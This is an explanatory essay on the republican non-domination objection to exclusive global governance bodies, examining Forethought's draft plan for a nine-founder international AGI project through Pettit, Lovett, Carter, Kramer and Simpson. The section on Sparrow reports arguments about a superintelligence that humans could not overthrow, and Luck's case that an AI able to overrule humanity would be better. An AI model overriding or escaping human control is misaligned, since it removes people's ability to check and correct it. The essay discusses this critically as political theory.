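# The republican non-domination objection to well-meaning but exclusive global governance bodies

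## What is domination, and what would an exclusive AI body look like?

The republican non-domination objection is an argument in political philosophy about international bodies that a few states run but whose decisions bind or strongly affect many others. It holds that such a body wrongs the people outside it even if it governs well, because they do not control its power over them and can only hope that it continues to govern well. "Republican" refers to a tradition that began in ancient Rome, not to the American party. Philosophers revived the tradition in the 1990s, mainly to think about citizens and their own state. The objection extends it to peoples who face an institution in which they have no seat.

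The objection can now also be raised against plans for governing artificial intelligence. Various writers have suggested that several governments should together build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people can do, and do it more cheaply. Most plans on this scale are general, but Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a list of founding states, percentages of ownership and a draft treaty, so it shows in some detail what an exclusive AI body could look like.

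### The kindly master

A slave might have a kind master who gives no orders, never punishes, and lets the slave work, travel and marry at will. On the familiar view of freedom as non-interference, a person is free to the extent that nobody obstructs what they might choose to do, so this slave counts as largely free. Republicans think this view must be wrong, because the slave does these things only with the master's permission, which the master could withdraw tomorrow, for a good reason or for none.

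In *Domination and Subordination*, the Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) traces the idea of domination to the Roman word *dominatio*, the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will. The Romans saw the slave as the model of an unfree person, however much the master let him do. Freedom as non-domination is the condition of the free person, who could choose within a standard range of choices, under the protection of the law, whatever other people wanted.

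Pettit builds the definition from single choices, such as a choice among options X, Y and Z. Another agent interferes in the choice by removing an option, replacing it with another, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent can remove an option by force, or by controlling an agenda so that the option never comes up. Replacement typically means attaching a penalty. If a country can still buy grain from its neighbour but will be sanctioned for it, it no longer has the option it had before. Misrepresentation includes both lies and subtler manipulation. Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, count only removal as interference. The wider definition makes a large difference in international affairs, because states seldom make an action impossible for one another but very often penalize it.

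An agent dominates a person in a choice when it has the power to interfere in that choice at will, or more or less at will, even if it does not use that power. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking for or against the government, but who lets the worker speak at election time. The worker can say what they like, but only because the employer permits it.

Such a power is traditionally called "arbitrary". Pettit uses the word descriptively to mean that the power is unchecked, not that its decisions are capricious or unfair, as in ordinary speech. A master with excellent judgement still holds arbitrary power over a slave. Other writers have read the word differently, but the descriptive reading has a practical advantage, because people can find out whether a body holds arbitrary power by looking at who can check it, without first agreeing on whether its policies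 are good. For an objection about exclusive bodies, what matters is whether the people subject to the power can check it themselves. If slave-owners only check one another's conduct, their slaves remain as dependent as before.

In this sense, a person is dominated when another agent has the power to interfere in their choices and they do not control that power, whether or not the agent uses it. A person enjoys non-domination when nobody holds arbitrary power over their important choices. Small unchecked powers are common, and any of them may be bad to some degree, but Pettit objects firmly only to power that reaches the basic liberties. These are the choices that people need in order to flourish in their society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house, making contracts and managing their own affairs. The list varies with technology and culture, so it may one day include access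 to advanced AI.

Under Pettit's proposed "eyeball test", people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This does not require complete protection. People may need no protection against trivial penalties, and social norms or the prospect of ostracism can sometimes restrain the powerful where no law does. A defender of an international body could find some support in this, since much of the restraint among states is also informal.

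A person is unfree while someone holds such a power over them, even if they learn of it only afterwards. The holder, however, must know of the power in order to have it. The dominating agent may also be a collective, such as a company or a government. Pettit is more guarded about collectives that are themselves dominated. He assumes that if the domination of a group matters, it matters because of its effect on the individuals within the group. On this view, a claim that a foreign body dominates Kenya must ultimately be a claim about how that body affects individual Kenyans.

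An institution may claim a right to rule because it produces good results (output legitimacy) or because of how it makes decisions and who has a say in them (procedural legitimacy). An independent central bank relies mostly on output legitimacy, and an elected parliament mostly on procedural legitimacy. The kindly master may have a lot of output legitimacy but has no procedural legitimacy. The objection is that a small group of well-meaning governments could end up in the same position towards the rest of the world.

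### The Forethought proposal

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote the proposal alone. His author page at the research group Forethought lists it under 26 January 2026 with no co-author. MacAskill presents it as work in progress, from a line of research he does not currently plan to pursue, and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He includes them so that others can see what they are criticising.

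MacAskill has in mind a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. He tentatively prefers it to a project run by the US government alone, to regulated private companies, and to a global project under the United Nations. He thinks most of the benefit would come from two features. The project should have a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a short time, so that it could slow down or pause during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems speed up AI research itself. It should also keep the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. Forethought ranks the coalition above a US-only project and below a UN-led one on legitimacy. That ranking follows the number of governments with a say, so "legitimacy" seems to be meant in the procedural sense. The UN-led project does worse in other respects because it is less feasible, would require more concessions to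 authoritarian countries, and could stall in the Security Council.

The proposed body, with the working name "Intelsat for AGI", is modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite-communications organisation that dates from 1964. It would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already have arrangements for sharing secrets. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which have hard power over AI development because the supply chain for advanced chips runs through them. The list excludes Taiwan to make China more likely to take part, and excludes China because MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse. Both could join later as non-founding members, as could any other government that buys equity and accepts the rules. The draft treaty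 extends the invitation to companies worth more than $1 trillion. However, the project could vote to reject an applicant that was willing to pay and comply.

Founders invest in proportion to their equity, which Forethought divides as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale in stages to non-founding members | 23% |

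Half of the 10 percent for countries in good standing is split equally among them, and the other half is split by population. If every UN member outside the founding nine qualified, each would get a little under 0.03 percent from the equally split half.

Votes are allocated by equity, but companies get no votes. Each country with more than 1 percent of the investment has a representative on the board of governors. A simple majority decides most questions, which in practice lets the United States decide them. Major decisions need two thirds of the vote. The main proposal also requires two thirds of the founders to agree, but the treaty draft in the appendix does not. The draft's list of major decisions is longer and includes the choice of company to build AGI, the constraints on the "model spec" (the document that sets out how the AI should behave), the deployment of models, enforcement, and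 whether a given non-member is in good standing.

The founders would also have physical safeguards against one another, and above all against the United States. Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil and half in other founding countries. Every founder's leadership would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and distribute parts of them among the founders, so that two thirds would have to agree to decrypt them. Outsiders would have no access to the kill switches and would hold no part of the weights.

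In the main proposal, members agree to ban all frontier training (the training of the most capable models) outside the project. Forethought's draft treaty replaces this ban with something closer to a licence. A member may train a model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic) only if the project approves, and only under oversight to verify that the model does not gain the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The project may change the threshold as algorithms improve.

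The same threshold applies to countries that never join. To be in good standing, a non-member must verifiably not have tried to train a model above it without the project's permission, and must not have launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return it receives:

- a fraction of the profits, and a "fair share" of newly valuable resources, with no formula for what is fair;
- paid access to the models that the project chooses to open up, and trade in products that AI has made possible;
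- a commitment that nobody in the project will use AI to violate any country's sovereignty.

Only members may buy frontier chips. Countries out of good standing get none of the benefits and lose all AI-related trade. The draft leaves unclear whether its commitment on sovereignty protects outsiders. The commitment covers "any country", but appears in the list of benefits that a state forfeits when it loses good standing. MacAskill describes the whole scheme as an enforcement mechanism that gives states that do not want to join a reason to keep to minimum safety standards. He also thinks that sharing the benefits is fairer.

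The treaty is meant to be temporary, and MacAskill wants to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. Definitive arrangements must follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee will decide when AGI has arrived. The interim rules could therefore still apply when AGI arrives and for several years afterward, which is presumably when the project's power would grow fastest. The draft contains no procedure for negotiating the definitive arrangements beyond the two-thirds vote for amendments, and it does not guarantee outsiders any part in the negotiations.

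MacAskill concedes that the founding group is, in Forethought's words, "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". Its nine countries hold less than a tenth of the world's people. He regrets this, but argues that a small group may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI, when the alternative is control by a single nation. A republican would accept the concession but say that the fault lies in the group's power over everyone outside it rather than in its membership, since a more representative list of founders could leave that power intact.

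### International agreements in late 2026

Nothing like Intelsat for AGI exists so far. On 9 November 2026, nine governments, including France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, among them Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). They promised common methods for evaluating frontier models, shutdown mechanisms and the sharing of information about incidents, but left oversight to national authorities. Neither the United States nor China signed, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Six days later, the US-led Pax Silica coalition on AI supply chains produced the San Francisco Declaration. The US State Department lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India,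 Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) repeated an early count of nine. According to the department's press release, quoted at length in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories will cooperate to safeguard sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, call for stronger enforcement of their national protections, and propose five working groups. They have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export regime, as Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) observed. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in China's official Science and Technology Daily, nevertheless called them an "exclusive small circle". When the presidents of China, Russia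 and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their joint text, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), did not mention AI. None of these agreements creates a body that could license or forbid a training run, and no international body appears to hold that power.

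## Why would rule by a well-meaning body wrong those outside it?

The objection to an exclusive body that governs well has four premises.

1. The body has the power to interfere in important choices of people outside it.
2. Those people do not control that power.
3. A power to interfere in people's choices dominates them if they do not control it, however its holder uses it.
4. An institution that dominates people is, to that extent, illegitimate.

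If all four premises are true, an exclusive body is to some extent illegitimate even when all its decisions are good. None of the premises is about motives or results, so a defender cannot answer the objection just by showing that the founders mean well.

Critics can attack each premise. Premise 1 is false if excluded states would only miss out on what the body offers, without being under its power. Premise 2 depends on who ought to control an international body, and on whether a right to join it, leave it or challenge its decisions gives outsiders enough control. The record of existing bodies that allow such challenges is also relevant. Premise 3 fails if depending on someone's goodwill does not reduce people's freedom as long as the goodwill lasts. Against premise 4, a defender can argue that good results justify the body, or that every realistic alternative would be worse. Because the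 premise includes the words "to that extent" and domination comes in degrees, a body could be somewhat illegitimate and still be the best arrangement available.

Premise 1 also assumes that the body is an agent. The political scientist Keith Dowding pointed out that, for any person, some coalition of others could stop them from doing something. If possible coalitions could dominate, everyone would be dominated all the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit and Christian List replied that a group dominates only if its members are organised to act together on shared intentions. Nine governments that could combine against Kenya do not yet dominate it as a group. A treaty with a board and a voting rule would give them that organisation, so founding the body could create a new source of domination even if the founders' combined strength stayed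 the same.

### Control without interference

Pettit gave the reasoning behind premise 3 in *Legitimate International Institutions* (2010), an essay that applies republican theory to bodies above the state. He argues that an agent can control what someone does without actively interfering, as long as it is able to step in if the person chooses something it dislikes. If the person's choices happen to suit the agent, it may not interfere for years, but the person still acts only with the agent's permission.

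Interference can also occur without domination. Suppose a man who wants to drink less tells his partner to hide the key to the whisky cupboard. That evening he asks for it and she refuses. She interferes by removing an option, but she does not dominate him, because she is following his own instruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a later version in which the key-holder must return the keys on twenty-four hours' notice, so the drinker can always get them back, though not on impulse.

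A country that has agreed to data centre inspections, and can end them by giving notice, is in the drinker's position. But a country that never agreed and cannot end them would be under someone else's power, even if the same inspectors asked it the same questions.

The encyclopedia's entry on republicanism also describes a case that resembles an excluded state's position more closely than the kindly master example does. An imperial power leaves a colony mostly alone. The colony then wins its independence, and its new government passes more laws than the empire did. If freedom were simply the absence of interference, the colonists would have become less free by governing themselves, which many people find hard to accept. In 1769, Joseph Priestley called the lightly governed American colonies servile because a parliament that could make them pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

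Priestley's argument works only if the power has no limit. A body with legal authority only over large training runs could not go on to tax people or close their newspapers. The colonial comparison therefore becomes stronger as other activities come to depend more on frontier AI.

Republicans explain these cases by saying that freedom must be robust, meaning that people need protection both in the actual world and in possible worlds where the powerful change their minds. The political theorist Frank Lovett concludes that self-restraint by the powerful cannot even reduce domination. Pettit allows one narrow exception, for inner obstacles that disable an agent as a deep-seated neurosis does. By this standard, a sincere promise from nine governments to use AI for everyone's benefit does not reduce their domination of outsiders unless someone else can hold them to it. Critics of premise 3 think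 this standard is far too strict.

### Justice and legitimacy

Premise 4 relies on another distinction in Pettit's 2010 essay, between justice, which concerns what an institution decides, and legitimacy, which concerns the basis on which it imposes its decisions. If a foreign power imposed a fair tax system on a country, the system would be just but illegitimate. An unfair tax system passed by a freely elected parliament would be legitimate but unjust.

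On this view, good results are evidence of justice but cannot make up for a lack of legitimacy, so "output legitimacy" would not be legitimacy. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, which is about the state, Pettit divides theories of legitimacy into those based on benefits, on merit and on will. He prefers those based on will, under which the state's will must not dominate its people, and argues that only the version requiring control by the people secures this.

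The case for Forethought's plan rests mostly on its benefits. When MacAskill concedes that the choice of founders is unjust, he conflates two complaints that Pettit would separate. If the project divided its gains fairly, it might do outsiders no injustice, but they could still complain that nobody had asked them.

In *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016), Pettit extends his theory of the state to international bodies. He argues for a world of many states in which no people is dominated by another state, a multinational company or an international agency. One could object to this extension because states hold a monopoly of power over residents who mostly cannot leave. Most international organisations have no such monopoly, and a country that dislikes one can often ignore it. An AI project with a monopoly on frontier training would be more like a state, since a country that disliked its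 terms could not get a licence elsewhere. The monopoly that MacAskill wants therefore also makes the project's legitimacy a serious question.

### The eyeball test

If domination comes in degrees, republicans need some way to say how much is too much. Pettit's eyeball test, of whether people can look one another in the eye, is meant to do this. In his 2026 paper, Pettit stresses that the test depends on whether a person has good reason for fear or deference because of someone else's power to interfere in their basic liberties, not on how they feel. The result is the same even if a timid person cowers before someone who has no power over them, a brave person defies a master who could ruin them, or someone defers to others because they want their affection. Protection against such power must also be equal, a condition Pettit takes from Cicero, who held that liberty is not liberty unless it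 is equal throughout.

The foreign minister of a country in good standing with Forethought's project might want to criticise it in public. A country that loses good standing loses all AI-related trade. Criticism is not a listed ground for losing it, but "aggressive action" against members is. That phrase is loose, and the project itself would vote on whether a country had committed any. The minister therefore has good reason to be careful, even if nobody on the board has ever made a threat. Ministers of small countries already have reason to be careful around large ones, but the project would give them more by making access to a vital technology depend on one body's vote.

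Pettit is ultimately concerned with individuals, so the minister's caution would matter because citizens could no longer count on their government to speak for them.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny, to whom Pettit's paper replies, would reject the objection before this point, because he thinks the real evil is subordination, or being ranked below another person. In his view, only natural persons can stand in that relation, so ranking an individual below a collective is a kind of category mistake. If he is right, an international body cannot itself subordinate anyone, though the officials who run it perhaps can. The objection to exclusive bodies must therefore appeal to domination, which a collective can exercise, and not to a dislike of inferiority alone.

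### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

Republicans agree that domination is arbitrary power but disagree about what makes power arbitrary. "Arbitrary" cannot mean unpredictable, because a slave who learns to read his master's moods does not become freer. It cannot mean discretionary either. The US Congress leaves the Federal Reserve a great deal of discretion, but the bank has to answer for how it pursues publicly known goals.

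"Arbitrary" also should not mean unjust or illegitimate, because premise 4 would then be true by definition. The encyclopedia's entry on republicanism adds that this reading would turn a theory of freedom into a general account of the human good.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit wrote that interference is arbitrary when it is not "forced to track what the interests of those others require", as those people themselves judge their interests. The philosopher Robert Sparrow quotes this passage in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). By this standard, a body that serves outsiders merely because it is kind still interferes arbitrarily, since nothing forces it to track their interests. So does a paternalist who decides what is good for them, since the standard is their own judgement of their interests.

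Lovett (2012), in *What counts as arbitrary power?*, argued against Pettit that "arbitrary" should be defined procedurally. On Lovett's account, power is not arbitrary if it is reliably controlled by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows. "Reliably" means that the constraints would hold through a wide range of changes in circumstances. This definition brings freedom close to the traditional idea of the rule of law.

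In later work Pettit prefers the word "uncontrolled". Interference is arbitrary if the people subject to it do not control it, directly or indirectly. The encyclopedia treats this as a clearer statement of the same idea, not a change of mind. The 1997 book supports that reading, since it already says that people must be able to contest decisions that fail to answer to their interests. But the earlier and later formulations give different results for a body that must serve people who have no say in it, and a well-meaning AI body could be in that position.

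In Forethought's draft treaty, the project's stated aim is to develop AI "for the benefit of all humanity". The treaty would include a commitment on sovereignty and a promise not to use AI for domestic persecution. Constraints on the model spec should keep the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. We can suppose that the founders are sincere about all of this.

As drafted, these promises fail all three tests because the founders could rewrite them. Amendments need two thirds of the vote, and the founders together hold 67 percent of the equity. If all other countries bought every share on sale and voted together, they would have 33 percent, just short of what they need to block a decision. Countries in good standing may not have votes at all, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. The main proposal adds a vote among the founders, but this only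 protects the founders from one another.

Under a stronger charter, the founders would publish exact rules for licences and good standing. They would appoint independent judges for life, who could overturn the project's decisions and would have to consider outsiders' interests as outsiders themselves describe them. The founders could change the charter only by unanimous vote. Outsiders still could not appoint a judge, bring a case or vote on an amendment.

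| Power is arbitrary if... | Kind body without a binding charter | Kind body with the stronger charter |
|---|---|---|
| nothing forces it to serve people's interests as they see them (early Pettit) | Arbitrary | Not arbitrary, if the judges learn what outsiders want |
| no effective, publicly known rules bind it (Lovett) | Arbitrary | Not arbitrary, if the rules would survive hostile governments |
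| the people subject to it do not control it (later Pettit) | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |

The conditions in the last column are demanding. With half of the project's computing power on American soil, it is not obvious how judges could enforce a ruling against an American government that had decided to ignore them. If they could, the body would meet Lovett's standard without giving outsiders a vote, but it would still dominate them in Pettit's later sense. Outsiders would have no control over the power they lived under, like a colony whose excellent governor and judge were both sent by the same distant capital.

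Even on the control reading, the stronger charter would narrow the domination of outsiders, though it would not end it. Pettit accepts that an external check reduces domination if it removes the option of interfering. If the judges could stop the project from violating a country's sovereignty, the project would no longer have that power over outsiders, and the question of who controls that power would not arise. But outsiders would still be subject to the discretion to grant licences and to raise or lower the training threshold, the founders' ability to repeal the charter unanimously, and the power of the judges themselves.

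Lovett's reading is easier to put into practice, because lawyers know how to write rules and test whether they work, whereas nobody has a settled account of what it would mean for eight billion people to control an international body. But rules can tightly constrain the powerful and still be unfair to others. A published and perfectly enforced rule could reserve all frontier chips for nine countries forever, and it would not be arbitrary in Lovett's sense. He could condemn the rule as unfair, but not as domination. Outsiders would resent it partly because other people made it for them, and the control reading explains this better.

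The two readings can also be combined. The political theorists Samuel Arnold and John Harris, quoted in Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), hold that power is arbitrary unless effective rules reliably constrain it and give the person subject to it control over its exercise. A rule that let outsiders bring a case before the judges would partly meet both conditions.

### Sparrow on friendly superintelligence

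Republican writing about AI says little about international bodies. *Digital Domination* (2025) remarks that Jamie Susskind's 2022 overview deliberately leaves global governance mostly aside, although republicans have long wanted to protect states from international domination. Sparrow's argument comes closest, but it is about machines.

Sparrow begins with the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if people are lucky, computers may decide to keep them as pets. Much AI safety research since then has tried to ensure that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain, would be friendly to humanity. Sparrow argues that even if this succeeded, people would be unfree because they would still be in the position of pets, however kind their owner. They would also fail the eyeball test, because they would have as much reason to pander to the machine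 as cats and dogs have to please whoever feeds them.

Sparrow considers several replies. A friendly AI might interfere only when this served people's interests, but a benevolent dictator might do the same. It might instead ask people what they want and then carry out their wishes, as an executive serves a legislature. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government has to justify itself to its citizens, and if they are not convinced, they have to be able to check it, if necessary by overthrowing it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence that was clever enough to defeat every attempt to limit it.

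A guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone does not satisfy Sparrow either, because the AI could still harm people if it wanted to. People would be free only if its design made it unable to act against their interests. He doubts that engineers could impose such limits, or that a machine with them would still count as an agent. Its fixed idea of human interests might also come to differ from what people wanted. He concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to do AI research at all, though he allows that in some circumstances people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets.

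Much of this carries over to a body of states. Outsiders could not vote the founders out, and outsiders' interests would be safe only as long as the founders cared about them. Forethought's plan to split the encrypted weights creates the kind of inability Sparrow asks for in each individual founder, but it does not bind the founders acting together.

States are worse than Sparrow's machine in one respect, because designers might at least try to give an AI permanent motives, while governments change with elections. The goodwill of nine governments in 2027 is weak evidence of their successors' goodwill in 2040.

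In reply to Sparrow, Morgan Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this must be bad. If Sparrow's argument worked, he says, nobody should want God to exist, because God could also interfere at will and nobody could remove God from power. Luck imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every alien civilisation that has advanced AI. He argues that an AI that could overrule humanity and stop the attack would be better than one that could not. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have while something could still stop them for the right reasons.

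A defender of an exclusive AI body could say much the same about a government training a dangerous model. But Luck's argument requires a dominator that interferes only when it is right to do so. He is not confident that even a friendly superintelligence would meet this condition, and no group of governments comes close. Stopping a wrongdoer also does not require uncontrolled power, since police forces do it under laws that the wrongdoer, as a voter, has a share in making.

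The analogy fails mainly because of differences in ability. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of governance tacitly assume that rulers and ruled have roughly equal mental abilities. To contest a decision, people have to be able to tell when a power is treating them arbitrarily. The gap in ability between the public and central banks or other expert bodies is real but limited, so legislatures and courts can still supervise them. Rost finds that a superintelligent ruler would fail four of six standards of good governance. Better institutions could probably fix two of these failures, but not the failure on non-domination, which Rost thinks would require new theory.

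A body run by human officials is manageable, because excluded governments can read its decisions, hire lawyers, form alliances and recognise a bad argument. Sparrow leans against building the machine because he sees no way for people to control it. Applied to a body of states, the same reasoning supports a milder conclusion, that the founders should give outsiders some control.

The difference may not last. Forethought's project is supposed to build superintelligence eventually, and outsiders could use only the models it chose to open up. If the board began to rely on a superintelligence to draft its rules and defend its decisions, a government that wanted to challenge them with weaker tools would be close to the position Rost describes, and the founders' own officials might be too.

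## Is dependence on goodwill a loss of freedom if the goodwill lasts?

Premise 3 of the objection is that a power people do not control dominates them however its holder uses it. Suppose a body of nine governments treats Kenya well for fifty years and never threatens it. A republican has to say that Kenyans were never fully free during that time. Defenders of freedom as non-interference think this mistakes a small risk of interference for a loss of freedom. Other critics think that nobody could be free by this standard, or that republicans have noticed a real wrong but are mistaken to call it a loss of freedom.

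### How likely is interference?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer agree that a slave with a kind master is less free than other people, but they explain this without the idea of domination. On their view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), people's freedom depends partly on how likely others would be to stop them if they tried to act. Slaves are less free because they face a higher risk of being stopped. In the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, Goldwater notes that Carter and Kramer thereby concede that the slave's unfreedom is contingent, which Pettit finds inadequate.

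Suppose two international bodies can each close the same ten options to a state, such as buying frontier chips or training a large model. One has a 1 percent chance of closing them in a given year, and the other has a 50 percent chance. On average the state loses a tenth of an option under the first body and five options under the second. Carter and Kramer would say the state is much freer under the first. Republicans would say both bodies dominate the state equally, if each could close the options whenever it liked and the state controlled neither body.

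The chance that a body interferes is the chance that it wants to, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it wants to. Carter and Kramer care about the overall chance of interference, while republicans care about the chance that the body succeeds if it wants to interfere. Lovett and Pettit (2019) make this fairly explicit in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, where they say that protection should make interference improbable whatever the powerful want, and however unlikely they are to want to interfere. A third body illustrates the difference. It always wants to close the options, but a court in which the state has a share stops it 99 times out of 100.

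| Body | Chance that it wants to interfere | Chance that it succeeds if it wants to | Chance that it interferes | Average loss, out of ten options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly and unchecked | 1% | 100% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Unpredictable and unchecked | 50% | 100% | 50% | 5 |
| Hostile and checked | 100% | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |

The state is equally free under the friendly body and the hostile one if freedom is judged only by the probability of interference. Republicans consider the hostile body by far the least dominating of the three.

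In real cases, unchecked power and a high risk of interference usually occur together. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (2008), Carter argues that the two theories therefore give very similar answers to questions such as who is freer than whom, despite defining freedom differently.

Carter and Kramer also count combinations of actions. Suppose one of the state's ten options is to criticise the body in public. If the state can take up any selection of the ten, including none, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible courses of action. Now suppose the body withdraws the other nine options from any state that criticises it. Each option is still open on its own, but the state has lost the 511 courses of action that combine criticism with something else. A liberal can thus explain, without mentioning domination, why a foreign minister who has to flatter the body is less free. But if the body would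 in fact tolerate criticism, those combinations are open, and on this view the minister has lost no freedom by depending on the body.

Pettit replies by distinguishing a board that can already cut Kenya off from a future alliance that might acquire the means to do so. Both give Kenyans a reason to worry, which grows with the probability of a cutoff. But only the existing board also gives them the complaint that they are already under someone's power, and they have that complaint however friendly the board becomes. Pettit can therefore agree that a board with a 50 percent chance of cutting Kenya off is more worrying than one with a 1 percent chance, while denying that Kenya is freer under the second.

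Republicans add that unused power changes how third parties behave. In a society that lets husbands control their wives, employers may hesitate to hire a married woman even if her husband would never object. Similarly, a company might avoid building a data centre in a country whose chip supply depends on a foreign board's vote. This example does not settle the matter, because Carter and Kramer could answer that the company is responding to the probability of interference.

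Kramer imagines a giant who could overpower a whole community but prefers to live apart from it, foraging and meditating. Kramer thinks the giant dominates his neighbours without making them less free. The neighbours seem to have little to complain about, but the story stipulates that the giant's character is permanent, and nobody can guarantee that for a board whose members change with every election. A 1 percent chance of interference each year becomes a chance of about 5 percent over five years and about 26 percent over thirty. Even on Carter and Kramer's view, then, a defender of an exclusive AI body needs to know how long the goodwill will last, and a new institution has no record from which to estimate this. Their view therefore supports a treaty that expires soon more than a permanent one.

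Boccacci (2023) takes a middle position in *Domination and Freedom*, arguing that domination lowers the quality of people's freedom but not its quantity. A government might have as many options under a friendly board as under no board, but be unable to rely on them for a twenty-year energy plan.

### Simpson's impossibility argument

Republicans who care about possible interference need to say which possibilities count. No legal system can rule out that someone will stab a pedestrian this afternoon, and if that possibility alone made people unfree to walk down the street, everyone would be unfree. *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* (Carter and Shnayderman 2019) makes this complaint about a related ideal. Republicans usually answer that freedom requires that others be unable to interfere with impunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the problem of how much punishment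 that would take, since some people would still be stabbed even if the courts convicted every attacker. The republican answer is also of little help to an exclusive AI body, because governments that cut off another country's trade seldom face punishment.

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, raises an objection that is more damaging because it starts from something republicans themselves need. In Pettit's theory, the state protects citizens from one another, and citizens protect themselves from the state by being ready to resist it through votes, protests and, as a last resort, revolution. No citizen can do this alone, so many people must hold the power to resist jointly. But people who can jointly control a state can also crush any individual. Simpson concludes that either the state dominates the individual or the people do.

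Simpson argues from a story about three masters and a slave. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two can together. In one version, one master wants to interfere and the other two refuse. Either of those two could cause the interference by changing her mind, so the slave depends on the goodwill of both. Oddly, this means that the kind masters dominate him and the hostile one does not. In another version, all three masters are kind. Simpson argues that they still dominate the slave, now jointly, because only their goodwill protects him and he would still be wise to stay on good terms with them.

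Simpson also describes a Dalit, a member of the castes once called untouchable, who draws water from a well that the upper castes use. Within living memory, villagers have lynched Dalits for this. In the example, everyone in the village has now sincerely rejected caste, and the man no longer thinks about being attacked. The villagers could still attack him together, since only their beliefs have changed. Simpson says that if a master's change of heart does not free a slave, the villagers' change of heart does not free this man either.

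The first version of the masters story could also occur under an AI treaty. Suppose that cutting off a country required the agreement of six of the nine founders, and that five were in favour. Any one of the other four could then cut it off by switching sides. The country would depend on the goodwill of all four, so on the republican view they would dominate it even though they opposed cutting it off.

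Simpson thinks republicans should give up the rule that only external checks make people free. On any plausible view, he says, people's freedom depends on other people's civic virtue, meaning their willingness to restrain themselves. He argues that people cannot avoid all such reliance on goodwill, but it does not follow that they should rely on it where a check is available, and a board is much easier to check than every possible crowd. A defender of an exclusive AI body therefore cannot use Simpson's argument to conclude that outsiders might as well rely on the founders' goodwill because everyone has to rely on somebody's.

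### When can a group act together?

Lovett and Pettit accept much of Simpson's reasoning, including the claim that virtuous self-restraint does not remove domination. But they deny that every group of people who could harm someone by acting together already has the power to do so.

Their example is a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could successfully attack her together, though none could alone. Even if two of them want to, they cannot do it unless each knows that the other wants to and both can see a way to go about it, such as a time and place to meet. Asking around would be dangerous, since most people would be horrified. These two neighbours might come to dominate the jogger, but they do not yet.

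Lovett and Pettit contrast them with the white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. When a Black customer walks in, everyone knows that if one of the white customers orders him to leave, the rest will back the order. They have not agreed on anything, and perhaps nobody will say a word, but they dominate him because they are a "capable team", a group that could act together as soon as its members wished to.

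This allows Lovett and Pettit to say that the people can check the state without dominating individuals. In a healthy democracy, people who protest against an abuse of the constitution can expect others to support them, and civic groups can organise the protest. Someone who tried to raise a mob against a randomly chosen neighbour could expect condemnation, partly because of the same norms. Lovett and Pettit admit that the people may be unable to check the state at all where the government intimidates them or where nobody cares about politics. The argument also depends on the neighbour being chosen at random, since a mob may gather easily against an unpopular minority.

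Governments are much more like the café customers than the neighbours in the park. They have embassies in one another's capitals and can ask about sanctions without risking arrest. Nine allies that already knew they would support one another against Kenya, and had a routine for agreeing on penalties, could dominate it without a treaty. A treaty would remove any remaining doubt. The reply to Simpson may therefore show that citizens can still have republican freedom, but the objection still applies to a group of powerful governments.

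Critics doubt that the reply works even among citizens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it seems somewhat ad hoc. Simpson (2019) answered that too many large or well-placed groups would still count as capable. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen (2023) thinks republican freedom might be possible, but that republicans describe the protection it requires too vaguely for anyone to be sure.

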